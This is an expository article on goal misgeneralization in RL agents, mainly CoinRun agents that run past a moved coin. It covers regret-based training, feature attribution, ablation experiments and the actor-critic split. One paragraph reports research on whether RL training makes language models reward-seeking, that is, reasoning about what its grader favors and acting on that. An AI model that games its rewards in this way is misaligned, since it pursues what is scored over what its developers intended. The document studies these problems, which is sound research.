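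Agents in other games needed a larger share of such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of grid maze, where between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 levels distinguished the intended goal from a proxy for it. Agents whose cheese was usually in the corner needed about 10% of levels with the cheese elsewhere before they reliably looked for it. Agents also needed about 10% in a game of keys and chests, but about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

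Their remedy is to train more on levels where the agent has high *regret*, which is how far its return $V(\pi;\theta)$ on level $\theta$ falls short of the best possible:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A second program, the adversary, looks for high-regret levels and gives them to the agent to train on. As long as the agent runs past moved coins, levels with moved coins have high regret, so the adversary selects more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets the worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on any mix of the available levels.

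With one exception, the practical versions of the method lowered the share of distinguishing levels that agents needed. In the corner maze, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which makes edited copies of levels and calculates the best possible return exactly, worked in all three games at every nonzero share. That return can rarely be calculated exactly, so it is usually estimated as the best return the agent has achieved on the level so far. In the game of keys and chests, this estimate was so poor that the editing version did worse than ordinary training.

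If there are no distinguishing levels, the adversary has nothing to select unless its edits can create some. In CoinRun, it would have to be able to move the coin. The designers would therefore have to let the coin's position vary, but they would not have to know that agents tend to run right.

### Which features agents latch onto

The coin experiment tests whether an agent follows an object or a position. Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment in which both cues, color and shape, were visual. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow color more than shape.

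Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment. They trained agents to reach an object with a given color and shape, in some cases followed by a second object, and then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally mattered more than color, with crosses having the strongest influence and black the weakest. Each agent had only one training run, and all used the same type of network. Together, the two results suggest that an agent's preference depends on the particular shapes, colors and network rather than on a general rule favoring color or shape.

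The agents' choices were still quite orderly. Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in about 90% of pairs left out of the fit. They then modeled how training produces the scores. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on an object with features $\phi^{(g)}$, the value it places on another object $\phi'$ is

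$$v(\phi') \propto \phi' \cdot S S^{T} \phi^{(g)}$$

where the matrix $S$ describes how quickly the network comes to value each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. With $S$ fitted only to agents trained on one goal, the model also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two.

Agents often kept valuing features of their first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more important and the agent learned less about the new feature. Similarly, a CoinRun agent may learn little about what the coin looks like because it already earns its reward by running right. Brown and Young didn't test position as a feature, so this is a guess.

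### Whether the agent made an error

One could object that the agent made no error, because getting the coin and reaching the end always happened together in the training levels. The agent learned one of two goals that fit all its experience, and the researchers then tested it on the other. Langosco and colleagues agree that their CoinRun and maze environments underspecify the goal, and write that this makes goal misgeneralization unavoidable if the algorithm's built-in preferences don't match the intended behavior.

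They still treat it as a separate problem from a badly written reward function, where an agent scores well while doing something the designers didn't want. CoinRun rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it is, so an agent that runs past the coin scores poorly on the same reward function that trained it. Checking that function for mistakes would not have revealed the problem. Shah and colleagues make the same distinction between wrong feedback and correct feedback that is consistent with several goals.

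The objection is fair for the original CoinRun experiment, but it doesn't apply to cases where training did favor the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the upper right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, although they sometimes lost reward by doing so. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. The agents could pick up shields for protection but got no reward for this. Those trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and got fewer apples as a result. In both games, agents could have earned more reward in training by following the intended goal more closely.

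These experiments don't show that the agent represents a goal internally. Early discussions of the problem focused on *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained network learns to search for ways to achieve an objective. Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate or address mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. A network that maps each image directly to a button press could run right and dodge saws just as well.

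### Variety in training language models

More varied training fixed the CoinRun agents' behavior, but it may not help language models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning, in the same way. *Physics of RL*, a blog post built around a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes *reward-seeking* more likely. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines this as actively reasoning about what would lead to high reward and acting accordingly, which can produce either intended or unintended behavior. In the toy model, variety has this effect because a habit of reasoning about reward can carry over between tasks, while skills specific to one task may not. The result depends on assumptions the post does not test, such as that reasoning about reward improves performance on average. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der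 Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively. The evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes models more reward-seeking at all is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported such an effect in an OpenAI model, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce it in the open model Olmo 3. If the hypothesis is right, variety has a different effect than in CoinRun because moving the coin makes running right fail on some levels, whereas adding tasks does not make reward-seeking fail as long as each task rewards whatever its grader favors.

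## Looking inside the trained networks

Watching an agent run past the coin doesn't show whether it fails to recognize the coin or recognizes it but ignores it. In 2020, a year before the first moved-coin results, Jacob Hilton and four colleagues examined a network trained on the original CoinRun to see which objects it detected. They trained it for about 2 billion steps with a new level in every episode, and it failed on fewer than 1% of levels. To make the network easier to interpret, they cut IMPALA's convolutional layers to five and removed the residual connections. As a result, most of the features that detect objects were in the third layer.

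### Tracing the value estimate back to objects

*Attribution* divides one of a network's outputs among the things that contributed to it. Hilton's team divided up the value estimate, which in CoinRun is roughly the chance of getting the coin. They could have measured how much the estimate changes when each activation in the third layer changes slightly, but an activation's effect can level off as it grows. They used *integrated gradients* instead, which adds up the effects as all the activations rise together from zero to their actual levels. If $A(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$, and $F$ is the part of the network that turns them into a value estimate, the attribution is

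$$\Phi(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The entries sum to $F(A(x)) - F(0)$, so each is a share of the difference between the estimate for this image and the estimate for a blank layer.

The team then grouped the layer's 32 channels into a few features and looked at the image patches that activated each feature most. One responded to buzzsaws, one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to anything moving right, including the player's character. Coins usually raised the value estimate, while saws and enemies lowered it. The features also explained some of the network's mistakes. In one episode, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for one step because the network mistook a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin.

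The labels are approximate. The coin feature also responded strongly to the painted velocity square when the character was running right at full speed.

### Blinding the agent to saws

To test whether the features mattered to the agent's play, Hilton's team edited the network. If $v$ is the direction in the layer's activations that corresponds to a feature, multiplying the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

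removes that feature and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The team built this step into the weights of the next layer and ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
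| Blinded to left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits had the effects expected from the labels and almost no others. The second edit also caused some deaths from enemies moving right, possibly because enemies turn around. Removing the saw feature caused only about 39% as many extra deaths as making the saws invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws.

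The edited layer feeds both the policy and the value function, so the experiment shows that the policy relies on the saw feature. Hilton's team edited only hazard features, so their edits don't show whether the policy used the coin feature at all.

### The diversity hypothesis

When the team trained a network on only 100 levels, its features were much harder to interpret. The value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps were left, and the features picked out irrelevant background objects. This led the team to propose the *diversity hypothesis*: a network tends to develop interpretable features for an aspect of a game, such as its objects, if and only if that aspect varies enough in training. A network that can memorize its training levels can do well on them without a general saw detector. Variety alone doesn't guarantee interpretable features,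 because they must also be useful for the task.

They tested the idea by training two networks on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers then scored eight features of each network on whether they consistently picked out the same objects and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels solved | Features rated interpretable |
| --- | --- | --- |
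| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

Both measures rise overall, but between 100 and 1,000 levels, success on new levels improved by 11 points while the features became no easier to interpret. The ratings are also noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave a score of 52.5% and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess from the value graphs how many levels a network was trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton's team called the results illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven. One of their own experiments fits the hypothesis poorly. They retrained the network with machine-generated sprites to add visual variety, but when they tried to generate images that would strongly activate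 particular features, they still got only clouds of color.

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared five kinds of CoinRun agent, training each on just 10 levels. Given the sweep's results, the paper's heatmaps may be of little use for understanding agents trained on thousands of levels.

The hypothesis also suggests why the coin is a hard case. CoinRun varies where saws, enemies and platforms appear, so a network gains from detecting each separately. But the coin always lies beside the end wall, so a network gains little from telling the two apart.

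### Whether the critic values the coin

The coin raised the value estimate in Hilton's network, but Langosco and colleagues found no such effect in their own agent. They compared the critic's average value estimate on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

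An example from Hilton's team shows how both findings could be right. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. It could also add 2 for the wall and nothing for the coin, which would match the critic that ignored the coin. All three give the same estimate on every normal level, so training doesn't favor one over another, and two networks with different architectures may well learn different ones.

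The researchers who moved the coin also ran Hilton's published network on their modified levels. It ignored the coin and ran right, just as their own agents did. When they repeated the attribution analysis on these levels, the coin generally no longer got positive attribution. They found several features that mixed coins with saws or colored ground, rather than one clear coin feature. In an episode they plotted step by step, the value estimate rose far more as the character neared the right-hand wall than around the coin.

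Hilton replied on the forum where the researchers had posted these results. He agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had doubts about the attribution analysis. His network was trained on the original game, while the modified levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the velocity squares, so more had changed than the coin's position. The researchers had also used the modified levels to choose which features to inspect, so they might have missed a coin feature with a weaker effect. If the effect was weaker, either the early layers were detecting the coin less well or the later layers were giving it less weight.

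The comparison of 950 images avoids the first two problems because it used an agent trained on the Procgen version and required no choice of features. But it tested a different network, so it can't show whether Hilton's critic still responded weakly to a moved coin.

### Attribution compared with changing the game

Attribution can also disagree with a direct test on the same network. Let $c$ and $w$ be the strengths of the coin and wall signals, from 0 to 1, and suppose the value estimate is $F = c + w - cw$, which equals 1 if either is fully present. With both present, integrated gradients gives the coin

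$$\int_0^1 (1 - \alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and the wall the other half. Yet removing the coin leaves the estimate at 1. (A coin on its own would raise this estimate, so the formula doesn't describe the critic that ignored the coin.)

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. It covers methods, including integrated gradients, whose attributions always add up to the change in output from a baseline and which treat features separately when the model does. For networks of reasonable complexity, and without further assumptions, a user of such a method can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the output would respond to a change in one feature. A positive attribution doesn't imply that more of the feature would raise the output, and a zero doesn't imply that the feature is irrelevant.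 The theorem limits what attribution can guarantee, but it doesn't show that Hilton's features are wrong. The editing experiment independently supports the saw feature, but the coin feature has no such support. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on changed inputs, which is essentially how the test with 950 images worked.

Researchers have often skipped this step. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that were based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output. Only three came with further experimental evidence. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a map highlighted a gap in the bricks, as though the agent were aiming for it. When the researchers mirrored the bricks, the highlight did not follow the gap. Similarly, agents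 playing *Pong* can appear to track the ball while relying on the opponent's behavior, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025).

### The wall the agent could walk through

The critic does not choose actions, so the actor may not be pursuing what the critic values. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin lies in training. An actor pursuing that position would have stopped there or come back, but the character kept moving right through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right rather than to stay where the critic's estimate was highest. On a normal level, the wall blocks the way and the coin ends the episode, so this difference has no effect.

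Part of the reason training tolerates such a mismatch is that the critic mainly serves as a baseline. In basic policy-gradient methods, the update for an action is proportional to the return minus a baseline $B(s)$. Averaged over the actions the policy might take, the baseline cancels out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[B(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] = B(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0$$

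The critic's value estimates can therefore be based on the wrong features of a situation without changing the average direction of learning. However, its errors do not cancel exactly, because PPO as used here also uses the critic to estimate part of the return.

Individual updates still depend on the baseline. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* that two levels can look the same to the critic at some moment but have different expected returns. If their true values are 0.9 and 0.5 and the critic predicts 0.7 for both, a return of 0.8 on the easier level is treated as better than expected, although it is below that level's average. When the researchers gave the critic, but not the actor, the identity of each training level, the actor's average normalized score on new levels across the 16 Procgen games rose by 40.8% with the better of two designs.

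In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what the actor and critic learn when each has its own network. The table compares the information in each network with that in a shared one, for PPO agents on Procgen.

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
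| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one frame to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two frames are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The two parts have different jobs. The right way to jump a saw is the same whether the coin is near or far, but the expected reward is not. Garcin and colleagues also prove that an actor that retains less information about the identity of its training levels has a tighter limit on its generalization gap. With $Z_A$ the actor's internal features, $L$ the training level, $n$ the number of training levels and values between $-D/2$ and $D/2$,

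$$\text{gap in return} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{n}\, I(Z_A; L)}$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The actor's 37% gain in information about future reward is surprising, since nothing trains it to predict reward. They trace it to the critic's influence on which situations the actor seeks out during training.

These results make the split at the wall less surprising but don't fully explain it. In the agent that walked through the wall, the actor and critic shared their convolutional layers and separated only after them.

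### Reading a goal from a network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied maze agents from the same project, which had learned to look for cheese near the top right corner. They found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, that tracked the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the agent's most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations was often enough to send the agent toward a chosen spot. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the 11 channels are not the only part of the network that tracks it.

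This is stronger evidence than attribution because it shows that the cheese signal changes what the actor does. It also shows that an agent known for ignoring cheese can still have a working mechanism for finding it. The agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Mini and colleagues could predict which from three distances with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. However, the cheese's position had varied within a small region during training, so tracking it was useful. Tracking the coin separately from the wall is much less useful in CoinRun.

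Researchers dispute whether such a mechanism amounts to a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, either from behavior or from a network's internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) agrees that there is no established method for attributing goals, but recommends combining both kinds of evidence. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) takes a third approach, showing people an explanation of an agent's decisions and asking them which goal it was pursuing. It counts the goal the agent was trained on as the correct answer. For a CoinRun agent that would be the coin, so "the right-hand end of the level" would be marked wrong.
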